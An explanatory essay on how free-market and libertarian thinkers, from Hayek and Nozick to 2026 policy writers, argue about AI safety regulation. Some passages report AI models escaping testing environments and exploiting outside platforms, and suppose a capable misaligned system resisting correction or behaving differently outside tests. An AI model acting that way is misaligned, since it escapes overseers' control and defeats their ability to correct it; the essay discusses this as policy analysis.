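# Making the case for AI safety rules to libertarians and free-market audiences

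## What libertarians and free-market advocates object to in AI regulation

AI safety rules are laws that require AI developers to guard against serious harm from their systems. In the United States, where most of the debate takes place, some of the firmest opposition comes from people who distrust regulation in general. Libertarians accept force, including force by the state, only, or almost only, to protect people, their property and their agreements. Classical liberals also favour free markets and a small state but accept some public tasks, such as national defence. These two groups and small-government conservatives make up the free-market audience. Advocates of AI safety have tried to persuade this audience from its own principles, for instance by appealing to the duty to pay for harm or the danger of a state with unchecked AI. Whether that can work depends on what the audience objects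 to.

The labels overlap in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and treats "classical liberal" as the more mature name for much the same view. He opposes laws against algorithmic discrimination, rules on misinformation, most limits on how businesses and consumers use AI, taxes meant to protect jobs, and any pause or ban on development. His one exception is that he thinks the state should help manage the risk that someone uses an advanced AI system to cause a catastrophe.

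### Rights, consequences and public choice

Some libertarians object to regulation because it rests on force. The non-aggression principle forbids anyone to start the use of force against another's person or property, and a regulation is a threat of force because a firm that ignores it is fined, and an owner who keeps refusing to comply may face prison. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known academic statement of this outlook, concludes that only a minimal state respects people's rights, one limited to protecting them against violence, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. On this view, a developer that trains a model on its own computers and sells access to willing customers has wronged nobody, and officials may not burden it merely because doing so would do good. The objection therefore applies even to rules that work, and it weakens only if dangerous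 development is itself a form of aggression.

Other free-market thinkers judge regulation by its results. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns local, temporary circumstances. Prices and competition put that knowledge to use without anyone having to gather it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has applied this "knowledge problem" to AI at length. An agency that writes rules for AI has to guess which designs, uses and dangers will matter. A firm that guesses wrong loses customers and changes course, but an agency may leave a mistaken rule in place for decades, and nobody sees the products it kept off the market. The argument depends on how markets correct mistakes, so it is strongest where mistakes are small and frequent, and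 much weaker where a single mistake could be too large to recover from.

Public choice theory gives free-market advocates a different reason to distrust regulation. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used economics to analyse politics, assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. This assumption leads easily to the idea of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. Officials can also pressure firms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it controls a company's access to revenue and "can extract concessions from frontier labs". Concessions that serve the public at first could later become a means of restricting speech.

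These grounds support different conclusions, so an argument for safety rules can fully answer one kind of libertarian and leave another unpersuaded. A cheap, effective rule that no firm could capture would satisfy someone who cares about consequences and someone who fears self-interested officials, but a strict believer in rights would still reject it. That believer would have no objection to a court order to compensate an injured person, but Ball despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how engineers design algorithms.

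### The institutions and the populist right

Five institutions produce much of the free-market work on AI policy. The Cato Institute in Washington and the Reason Foundation, which publishes *Reason* magazine, are straightforwardly libertarian. The Mercatus Center, at George Mason University in Virginia, hosts economists in the tradition of Hayek and Buchanan. R Street also favours free markets but works more closely on the details of legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy group with roots in Silicon Valley, is the most willing of the five to give the state a role where national security is at stake.

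Libertarians and free-market advocates object to different things in AI regulation. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, an article on the R Street Institute's site, warns that even a disclosure law may expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance costs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attacks federal control over model releases largely because it is arbitrary: "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The centre-right American Enterprise Institute has gone further towards the advocates of safety rules. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

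Populist conservatives differ from all of these groups, although they vote for many of the same candidates. They distrust technology companies at least as much as they distrust the government, and they will use the government against the companies. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a September debate between Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, and the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition of growth through new technology, alongside the railroads and the 747. Allen complained that billionaires were making decisions for people they had never consulted, and saw intervention by "big daddy gummint" as the only remedy. A libertarian can share Allen's resentment and still object to government intervention.

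That debate took place in the month when public concern about AI surged. A prominent resignation from the AI company Anthropic had just prompted new calls for regulation. By the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Neither figure isolates libertarians, since "conservative" covers both Allen's allies and Lonsdale's. But the public mood itself made some libertarians wary. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, on Cato's blog, Schlott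 (2026) professed suspicion when "everyone all of a sudden becomes very populist and passionate about an issue".

### Harm to others and catastrophic risk

Most arguments for regulation that free-market economists take seriously begin with an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to bear it, such as smoke from a factory. One remedy is tort liability, the duty to pay for harm done to others, which victims enforce by private lawsuit. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. The other is regulation in advance, which sets rules that a firm must meet before any harm occurs. Free-market writers generally prefer tort because it acts on harms that have happened rather than harms that an official imagines, and because it lets the firm work out how to avoid them.

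Tort law deters only a defendant that can pay. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot cover the damages judgment-proof. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of such an attack by one percentage point. It would spare the public an expected loss of $50 billion but save the company at most $8 billion, because the company cannot lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $20 billion, a firm that weighs only its own losses will skip it. Because this argument rests on market incentives, it can persuade readers who would dismiss an appeal to the wisdom of regulators.

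Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or of damage beyond what any firm could pay for, with human extinction as the extreme case. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, sets a much lower bar, covering incidents with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three ways such an incident could happen: a model helps someone build or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon; it commits a cyberattack or an act like theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general models, could often pay a $1 billion judgment. For harms near the bottom of the bill's range, the risk of insolvency is therefore no reason to go beyond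 tort law.

The risk of misuse is simple to explain, because a model that supplies expert skill in hacking or biology lets one person attempt what once took a trained team. Loss of control is harder to picture. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test it in a sample of situations. A model may pass those tests and behave differently elsewhere, and a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching the goal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed a public statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

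Recent events have made the concern less abstract. The California governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It also cites companies' efforts at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A governor arguing for new powers has reason to stress danger, and escapes from a test environment are still far from catastrophe. Ball accepts the risk of misuse but doubts the risk of extinction. Many in the free-market audience concede less than he does, and he complains that libertarians have mostly chosen to deny catastrophic risks altogether.

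### From disclosure to a halt

"AI regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in how much control they take from developers. The usual order, from least to most intrusive, is as follows.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it occurs | Ordinary tort law |
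| Compulsory insurance | Buy cover against such claims before operating | Car insurance, which nearly every state requires |
| Outside audit | Let independent reviewers check its safety measures | The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act |
| Testing before release | Put the model through outside tests before customers can use it | California's recommendations of November 2026 |
| Licensing | Get official permission before release | Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration |
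| Halt to development | Stop building or using a model, or a whole class of models | California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement |

Licensing goes much further than testing because it makes release depend on an official's consent, and the James Madison Institute fears the leverage this gives the government. A test produces information that the developer, its customers and its insurers can use. Powers to halt AI development also vary widely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a single model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would be subject to court review and would expire after 45 days if provisional or 90 days if final. A general moratorium on training more capable models would have no such limits built in.

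Free-market readers will not all accept the order of the table. A strict believer in rights will put liability at the top, because it uses force only against someone who has harmed another, whereas compulsory disclosure applies even to firms that have harmed nobody. A reader worried about the knowledge problem will rank disclosure high and licensing low, because officials need to know much less to apply disclosure rules. A public choice theorist will look at how much discretion each measure leaves to officials, since a vague duty to publish "adequate" plans could give an agency more power than a precise test with a published pass mark.

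### American AI policy in December 2026

The states have moved first. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most heavily to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (law firm Venable, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a law on the same model in July 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, up to June the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones close to industry practice passed. California may now break that pattern, since the November recommendations call for mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Washington, meanwhile, has tried to establish preemption, federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces a year of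 attempts, beginning with an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. None of the main attempts was a statute, but the FRONTIER Act would be. In its July form, it would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand, and a Democratic House takes up the question in January. Free-market principles conflict on preemption, because a single national rule is cheaper for business but moves power from the states to Washington.

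The federal government has a "voluntary framework". President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both conclude that the system is licensing in all but name. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that,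 as of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

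## The case that AI needs no special safety rules

Many free-market writers think that neither Congress nor the states should add to the law that already applies to AI. They had to defend that position in September 2026, when the Anthropic resignation set off calls for a pause. Within days, free-market institutes had published Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) and the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. The case rests on four claims, which are that existing law covers the danger, that forecasts of doom have a poor record, that delay leads to lost lives and wealth, and that whoever wants to restrict AI must prove the need. These claims are independent, so someone could admit that existing law has gaps and still think that filling them would do more harm than good.

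### Hayek and the pretence of knowledge

Adam Thierer made the philosophical case in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. His targets include moratoria, government-controlled "kill switches", nationalisation of the leading labs, licensing modelled on drug approval, and more than 1,800 state bills. They remind him of the economic calculation debate of the early twentieth century, in which some socialist economists held that a planning board could set prices by solving equations. Hayek answered them with his knowledge problem.

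Thierer sees the same mistake in much discussion of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. Drawing on Hayek, he argues that alignment "is not a computable math equation" and that treating it as one leads to authoritarian proposals. Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", criticised economists for claiming they could steer an economy using the few quantities they could measure. An official who decides how AI may develop similarly cannot measure which risks people would accept for which benefits, and people disagree about this. Thierer therefore asks "Aligned with whose values?" and worries that technical alignment will become a pretext for political control.

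This objection is strong against a rule that models must be "fair" or must not spread misinformation, because an official would have to settle questions on which citizens disagree. It is much weaker against a rule on nerve agents. Alignment also includes the technical problem of getting a system to do what anyone at all intended. A model that breaks out of its test environment is not acting on Republican or Democratic values, so asking whose values should prevail does not help much.

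Hayek's argument also depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Only a handful of companies know what a frontier model can do, so far as anyone does, and the price of a subscription doesn't reflect the harm the model might do to strangers. Officials know less than the companies, and the companies sometimes discover a model's abilities only after release. That is a good reason to distrust rules that tell engineers how to design a model, but a weaker reason to distrust a rule against a particular harm. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that the state may prohibit certain poisonous substances or require precautions in their use. He thought such rules were compatible with competition, provided that the benefits outweighed the costs.

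Some advocates of safety concede part of Thierer's point. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, read Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) on Thierer's recommendation. Postrel divides people into those who trust open-ended experiment and those who want stability or central direction. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) found that this division explained the disputes over AI safety in 2023 and 2024 surprisingly well, and that there was plenty to criticise in the safety camp's ideas.

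### Whether existing law already covers the danger

Thierer's programme is "permissionless innovation". As summarised in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the government would enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards. Chisholm gives the same advice in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Fraud, hacking and murder remain crimes when the criminal uses AI, and a careless company can still face a lawsuit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". Legislators already propose hundreds of technology-specific measures a year at the federal level alone, and the article cites regulatory capture as one reason for restraint.

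Kristian Stout makes a more practical version of the case in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Dean Ball. He grants that AI is risky, as are electricity, aviation and teenage drivers, but asks "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed rule acts at that point. For instance, if the danger is that someone will order the ingredients of a pathogen, a check on suppliers of synthetic DNA may do more good than a rule about language models, and it would also stop a criminal who never used AI.

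To establish that existing law is enough, its defenders would have to show, for each danger, that some law gives the person best placed to prevent it a reason to do so. This is hard for several of the worst cases. Hacking statutes punish the hacker, who may live in a country that won't extradite him, but generally not the developer. Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, so if a model carried out an attack that no human intended, prosecutors might have nobody to charge. Outside the states with new frontier AI laws, a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally might break no rule until something went wrong. Private lawsuits do reach developers, but, as already described, no company can pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth.

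Few of the more careful opponents claim that current law is complete. In his 2023 paper *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel lists reliance on existing regulation as an option that policymakers should examine before writing anything new, and allows that there may be gaps. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Cato's Londono sees room for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". They defend a presumption in favour of existing law, but a specific gap can justify a new rule.

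In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden calls self-regulation the obvious way to fill the gaps. He points out that AI companies employ safety experts and catch misuse. Anthropic, for example, had recently reported foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons. Companies do have reasons to avoid scandals and lawsuits. But several of their chief executives had just said in public that the industry should do more, and some had asked for regulation. Hyden himself suggests this may be because they find it easier to agree on a principle than to act in unison. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. A free-market economist would expect such an agreement to fail even if it were legal.

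### The record of doom forecasts

Hyden opens with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly predicted that the world would end on 21 December 2012. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is a better example. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but farmers raised their yields instead. Another is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks primitive. People who remember these episodes have some reason to discount the next warning. Huddleston draws an encouraging lesson from the past, that people have found ways to balance risks "without shutting down innovation".

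This record is poor evidence against a forecast of extinction, because if an earlier one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. People looking back will always find that such forecasts failed, whether their ancestors were safe or just lucky. Lesser disasters do leave survivors, and the record of predicting them is mixed. Epidemiologists, for example, warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, and they were right.

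*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, makes the sceptical argument more carefully. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often a type of event has happened before, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. The essay calls this "only mild comfort", since the past is a limited guide to the future. It also questions whether anyone can forecast usefully more than about five years ahead. That is a fair objection to precise probabilities of doom, but it applies equally to confidence that nothing will go wrong.

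A useful test would use dated predictions about AI by people who understand the technology. Hyden quotes two from September. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said that on many of the most aggressive scenarios "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. If things are plainly not out of control by then, his judgement should count for less. A colleague who did not resign put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That forecast is much harder to check. Even if 10% were exactly right, humanity would survive the decade nine times out of ten, so its survival would count only slightly against the forecast. Staff at AI companies are hardly neutral judges of how powerful their product will become, but unlike the Mayan astronomers, they have examined it closely.

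### The cost of delay and Pascal's mugging

The investor Marc Andreessen put the case against delay bluntly in a 2023 manifesto: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in John Q, *The red flag (not that one)*, 2026). The reasoning is sound. When a useful drug arrives a year late, patients die who would have lived, and hardly anyone blames the delay. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply the vitamin A that many poor children lack. By some estimates, precautionary rules on modified crops kept it off the market for up to ten years. Winter and Bullock, who want much more government action on AI than Thierer does, add the example of nuclear power. They judge that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to compete. Hyden fears for the economy,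 new medicines and military technology, and expects China to move ahead if the United States stops.

Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. John Q describes what happened next. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, and scrapped speed limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. Britain then introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and road deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Annual road deaths are now below 2,000, even though there is far more traffic.

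So the lack of a rule can kill people too. But the story also partly supports Andreessen's side, because Britain learned by trial and error. It removed the limit, saw how many people died and reversed the decision. It could do so because 7,000 deaths a year, terrible as they were, left the country intact and able to pass a law, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

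To show that a rule causes more deaths than it prevents, an opponent would need to know how long it delays AI, how many lives AI would have saved in that time, and how much the rule reduces the risk. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year and that a rule delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16,000. Almost any precaution seems to meet that threshold, which would be even lower if the calculation included people not yet born.

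Broughel distrusts the calculation. He calls this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal thinks this very unlikely and refuses, so the mugger raises the reward. However small a chance Pascal gives the promise, some reward is large enough to outweigh it, so if he always follows the expected value he must hand over his wallet. A government that reasoned this way would pay any amount to anyone who described a bad enough disaster. In such cases, Broughel would set the multiplication aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy works. He accepts that such evidence may justify heavy spending.

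The comparison to Pascal's mugging fits only when the probability is tiny and has no evidence behind it. Ten per cent is not tiny. Homeowners insure against fires that strike well under one house in a hundred each year, and people consider that sensible. Calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging doesn't settle whether it is more like the mugger's promise or a house fire, which depends on the facts.

Broughel has a better point about remedies. The calculation should use the amount by which a particular rule reduces the risk, which may be close to zero even when the risk is large. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate can still think that a six-month pause in one country would achieve nothing, or would help a more reckless developer elsewhere. Broughel makes this kind of objection to the 2023 open letter, which called for such a pause and assumed that more computing power meant more danger. Winter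 and Bullock add that the potential benefits can be enormous too, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### The burden of proof and the right to compute

When nobody knows these quantities, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Broughel puts it on the regulator, drawing on procedures that federal agencies are already supposed to follow. The regulator must demonstrate a problem, define the result it wants, list the alternatives, including doing nothing, and rank them. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, so a few alarming anecdotes are not enough. The strictest form of the precautionary principle puts the burden on the developer, who may not proceed until the product is proved safe. Hardly anyone could meet that standard for a new technology, and Winter and Bullock reject it as firmly as Broughel does.

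Broughel also argues that the default should be "resilience" rather than prevention by rule. By resilience he means leaving markets to adapt and grow rich enough to cope. Resilience wins in four of his eight scenarios, but those are the cases in which human-level AI proves impossible or harmless, or in which no policy could work. Either approach might be best in the other four, which include every case where the danger is real and a remedy is feasible. Counting scenarios also treats them all as equally likely, which is implausible.

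If a safety rule requires proof, and proof means statistics on past harm, then no rule against an unprecedented catastrophe can ever be justified, however strong the other evidence. Broughel sees this problem and accepts the strictest oversight for risks that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible", such as software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. He also admits that waiting to see what happens may fail for existential risks, though he presumes that there would be early signs. Winter and Bullock reply that a government needs years to hire experts and set up secure testing, so one that waits for unmistakable signs will probably act too late. They recommend building that capacity now and avoiding strict rules until the government knows more.

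They also suspect that the hands-off position depends on doubt, often unstated, about how capable AI will become. Almost nobody wants an open market in nuclear weapons. A libertarian who expects AI to remain an ordinary product and one who expects it to rival nuclear weapons may share every principle and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. This explains why the argument so often returns to forecasts, even among people who say they are arguing about liberty.

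Montana put the opponents' position into law in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212), which treats the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources as part of the fundamental rights to property and free expression. A state or local measure that restricts them must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that censor speech, and few survive it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has since offered its own version to other states.

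The Act does set a rule for critical infrastructure. Where an AI system controls such a facility wholly or in part, whoever deploys the system must draw up a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The duty is modest. It requires no outside test or official approval, and it applies to the operator of the power plant or waterworks, not to the company that trained the model. Still, even a legislature that declared a right to compute chose to regulate in advance rather than wait for an accident at a power station. The Act also leaves the state free to argue that preventing mass death is a compelling interest, as it surely is. The dispute would then be over whether a particular rule was "demonstrably necessary", a legal version of Broughel's demand for evidence. Since a state cannot bind Congress,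 the Act offers no protection against a federal rule.

### The evidence of 2026

In 2023 Broughel could reasonably call the existential risk from AI "currently hypothetical" and treat the feasibility of human-level AI as an open question. Opponents of regulation still call the danger speculative, and there is now more evidence to test that claim.

People are already misusing AI for cyberattacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that many of them probably involved AI. On 5 December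 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

The same British warning partly supports the opponents. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. That suggests better security and existing criminal law could deal with the problem. None of these reports describes a catastrophe. They do establish that strangers will use capable models to attack infrastructure as soon as they can get them. The next question is how much harm a better model would let them do.

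Evidence on loss of control is thinner and doesn't clearly support either side. In October METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

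Opponents of special rules can fairly point out that the independent reviewer agreed the risk was low. But a safety margin that depends on the models' limited ability shrinks as they improve, and the companies are improving them as fast as they can. The review also counts against Hyden's confidence in self-regulation, since it found the weakness in the company's assessment of itself. It does not prove that any model has dangerous goals, so a strict reader of Broughel's rules could say that the regulator still hasn't met its burden. But someone who thinks this mistake might be impossible to correct will find it strange to treat uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

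Ball complains in Hyperdimensional that libertarians have mostly chosen to deny catastrophic risk. This is fair to some of these writers. Thierer describes the public alarm as a panic. Hyden quotes President Trump calling the whole thing a hoax and leaves readers to decide whether he or the AI industry is telling the truth. The complaint does not fit Broughel, who says what evidence would change his mind, or Frazier (2026), a Cato scholar whose commentary *The AI Future* rejects both "doom" and "delirium" in favour of "rights-respecting, iterative governance". Denial appeals to people who dislike every available remedy, because if there is no danger they never have to choose one.

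Ball's own approach requires less certainty either way. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he took the possibility of superintelligence seriously but declined to base policy on a single prediction of the future. He preferred measures that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens, and thought many steps to prevent catastrophe would also make ordinary AI products more reliable.

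## Whether endangering others with AI violates their rights

The non-aggression principle allows force in defence. If a developer already wrongs people by putting their lives at risk, stopping the developer is defence, and even a strict believer in rights could support it.

The argument begins with a rule that all libertarians accept, that nobody may injure or kill another person without consent. Its second premise is that someone who exposes others to a serious chance of death also wrongs them, or at least owes them compensation. Its third is that frontier developers expose everyone alive to such a chance, and almost nobody has agreed to it. It follows that developers owe the public compensation, and that others may stop them if they cannot or will not pay. Even if the danger is real, the argument depends on extending the rule from harm to the risk of harm, and libertarians disagree sharply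 about whether to do so.

Classical liberals have less trouble with this question. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets out the harm principle, which lets society restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. In his view, even "a definite risk of damage" to others, like "a definite damage", takes an act outside the province of liberty. He was even willing to make sellers of poison record each buyer's name and ask what the poison was for. A reader who follows Mill can accept some rules before harm occurs, and will mainly want to know whether the risk from AI is "definite" enough.

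### Nozick on risky acts

Robert Nozick gave a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to risk. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks why the law should not let others cross it if they pay the victim enough to leave him no worse off. One reason is fear. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises the same sum, he will spend the month in dread. So will many people who are never attacked and therefore never paid. Nozick gives two further reasons that also apply to an AI catastrophe. Money cannot make up for some injuries, and whoever crosses the boundary may be unable to pay.

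Nozick does not conclude that the law should forbid every boundary crossing, because people have accidents and often cannot find or ask those they might hurt. Trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, yet people tolerate trains and mines because they are useful. The law could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act that exceeds some threshold, but the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so the threshold would have to be a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone already reaches it. Nozick admits that he cannot see a principled place to draw the line.

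In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Peter Railton (1985) raises this difficulty as an objection to the whole natural-rights tradition descended from John Locke. Theories in that tradition usually support laissez-faire, but Railton argues that they "present a different face" when applied to pollution. A strict right against any boundary crossing would forbid exhaust fumes, and a ban on imposing any risk would forbid driving, flying and most of ordinary life. A libertarian who condemns AI development merely because it endangers strangers would have to condemn all of these too, so the argument needs some reason to treat AI differently.

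The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses, suggests that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death because everyone gains the same freedom in return. This may explain why driving is acceptable, but it fits frontier AI badly, because a handful of companies train these models and nobody else can impose a similar risk on them. The public gets useful products, but customers can't choose to have them without the danger, and people who never use AI face the danger too.

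Where forbidding a risky act seems too harsh, Nozick considers making the actor compensate either the people he actually hurts or everyone he exposes to the risk. Paying only the injured is much cheaper to administer. It can work for deaths too, because the payment can go to the victim's estate, and people can sell the right to it while they are alive to a company that buys many such rights. The scheme would fail for extinction, because the company would die with everyone else and so would never buy the rights. Nozick thought that if nobody can compensate the dead, the next best policy might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk.

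Nozick also worried about people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Forbidding every act that the actor's money or insurance does not cover would outlaw a great deal of harmless behaviour, but if such acts are allowed, he asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" His "principle of compensation" lets people forbid a dangerous act for their own security, but requires them to make up for any special disadvantage this causes. They owe something to an epileptic who may not drive and must hire taxis, but nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who must give up an unusually dangerous process and has other profitable ones. A frontier developer that can sell safer models is in the manufacturer's position. People whose livelihood depended on AI tools would be closer to the epileptic's, so a ban on all AI would probably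 require compensation.

Nozick's discussion of war implies different conclusions about loss of control and misuse. Suppose a country is about to use a new device that has a 5% chance of conquering its neighbour and will otherwise do nothing. Nozick thinks the neighbour may attack first in self-defence. But it may not attack a country that is merely growing stronger, even if the chance of eventual war is the same, because that war would require a further wrongful decision. An AI system that might escape its developer's control resembles the device, because it could cause harm without the developer doing anything more. Misuse requires a further decision by a criminal. One version of Nozick's principle would protect acts that are harmless in themselves but help wrongdoers, such as publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems. The rights argument is therefore stronger against extinction through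 loss of control than against misuse, although Dean Ball fears misuse and doubts that loss of control will lead to extinction.

Nozick conceded that he had not fully worked out his principle, and other philosophers have criticized it. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, called Nozick's treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken". Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's case for even a minimal state fails at every step. Without a state, people would still have a right of self-defence, but it would not permit them to attack a laboratory. Nozick held that others may stop anyone who uses an unreliable procedure to enforce their own rights, and one person's private estimate of the chance of doom is extremely unreliable.

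### Rothbard's demand for proof

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, took a much narrower view of what counts as a wrong. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Rothbard, 1982) rejects Mill's "harm" as too vague. If Bob wins the love of the woman Jim hoped to marry, he does Jim great harm, but nobody thinks Jim may use force. Rothbard would therefore prohibit only physical invasion of someone's body or property. He would allow force in self-defence only once an attacker has begun an "overt act" that threatens an imminent invasion. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he required a threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct", because he feared that allowing force against vaguer threats would excuse any tyranny.

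His standard of proof is just as strict. Someone who complains of pollution that nobody can see or smell must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular polluter caused actual harm, and if the court remains unsure, it must do nothing. He writes, "Hunch, conjecture, plausibility, even mere probability are not enough." Higher rates of lung cancer among smokers would not satisfy him, since many smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do.

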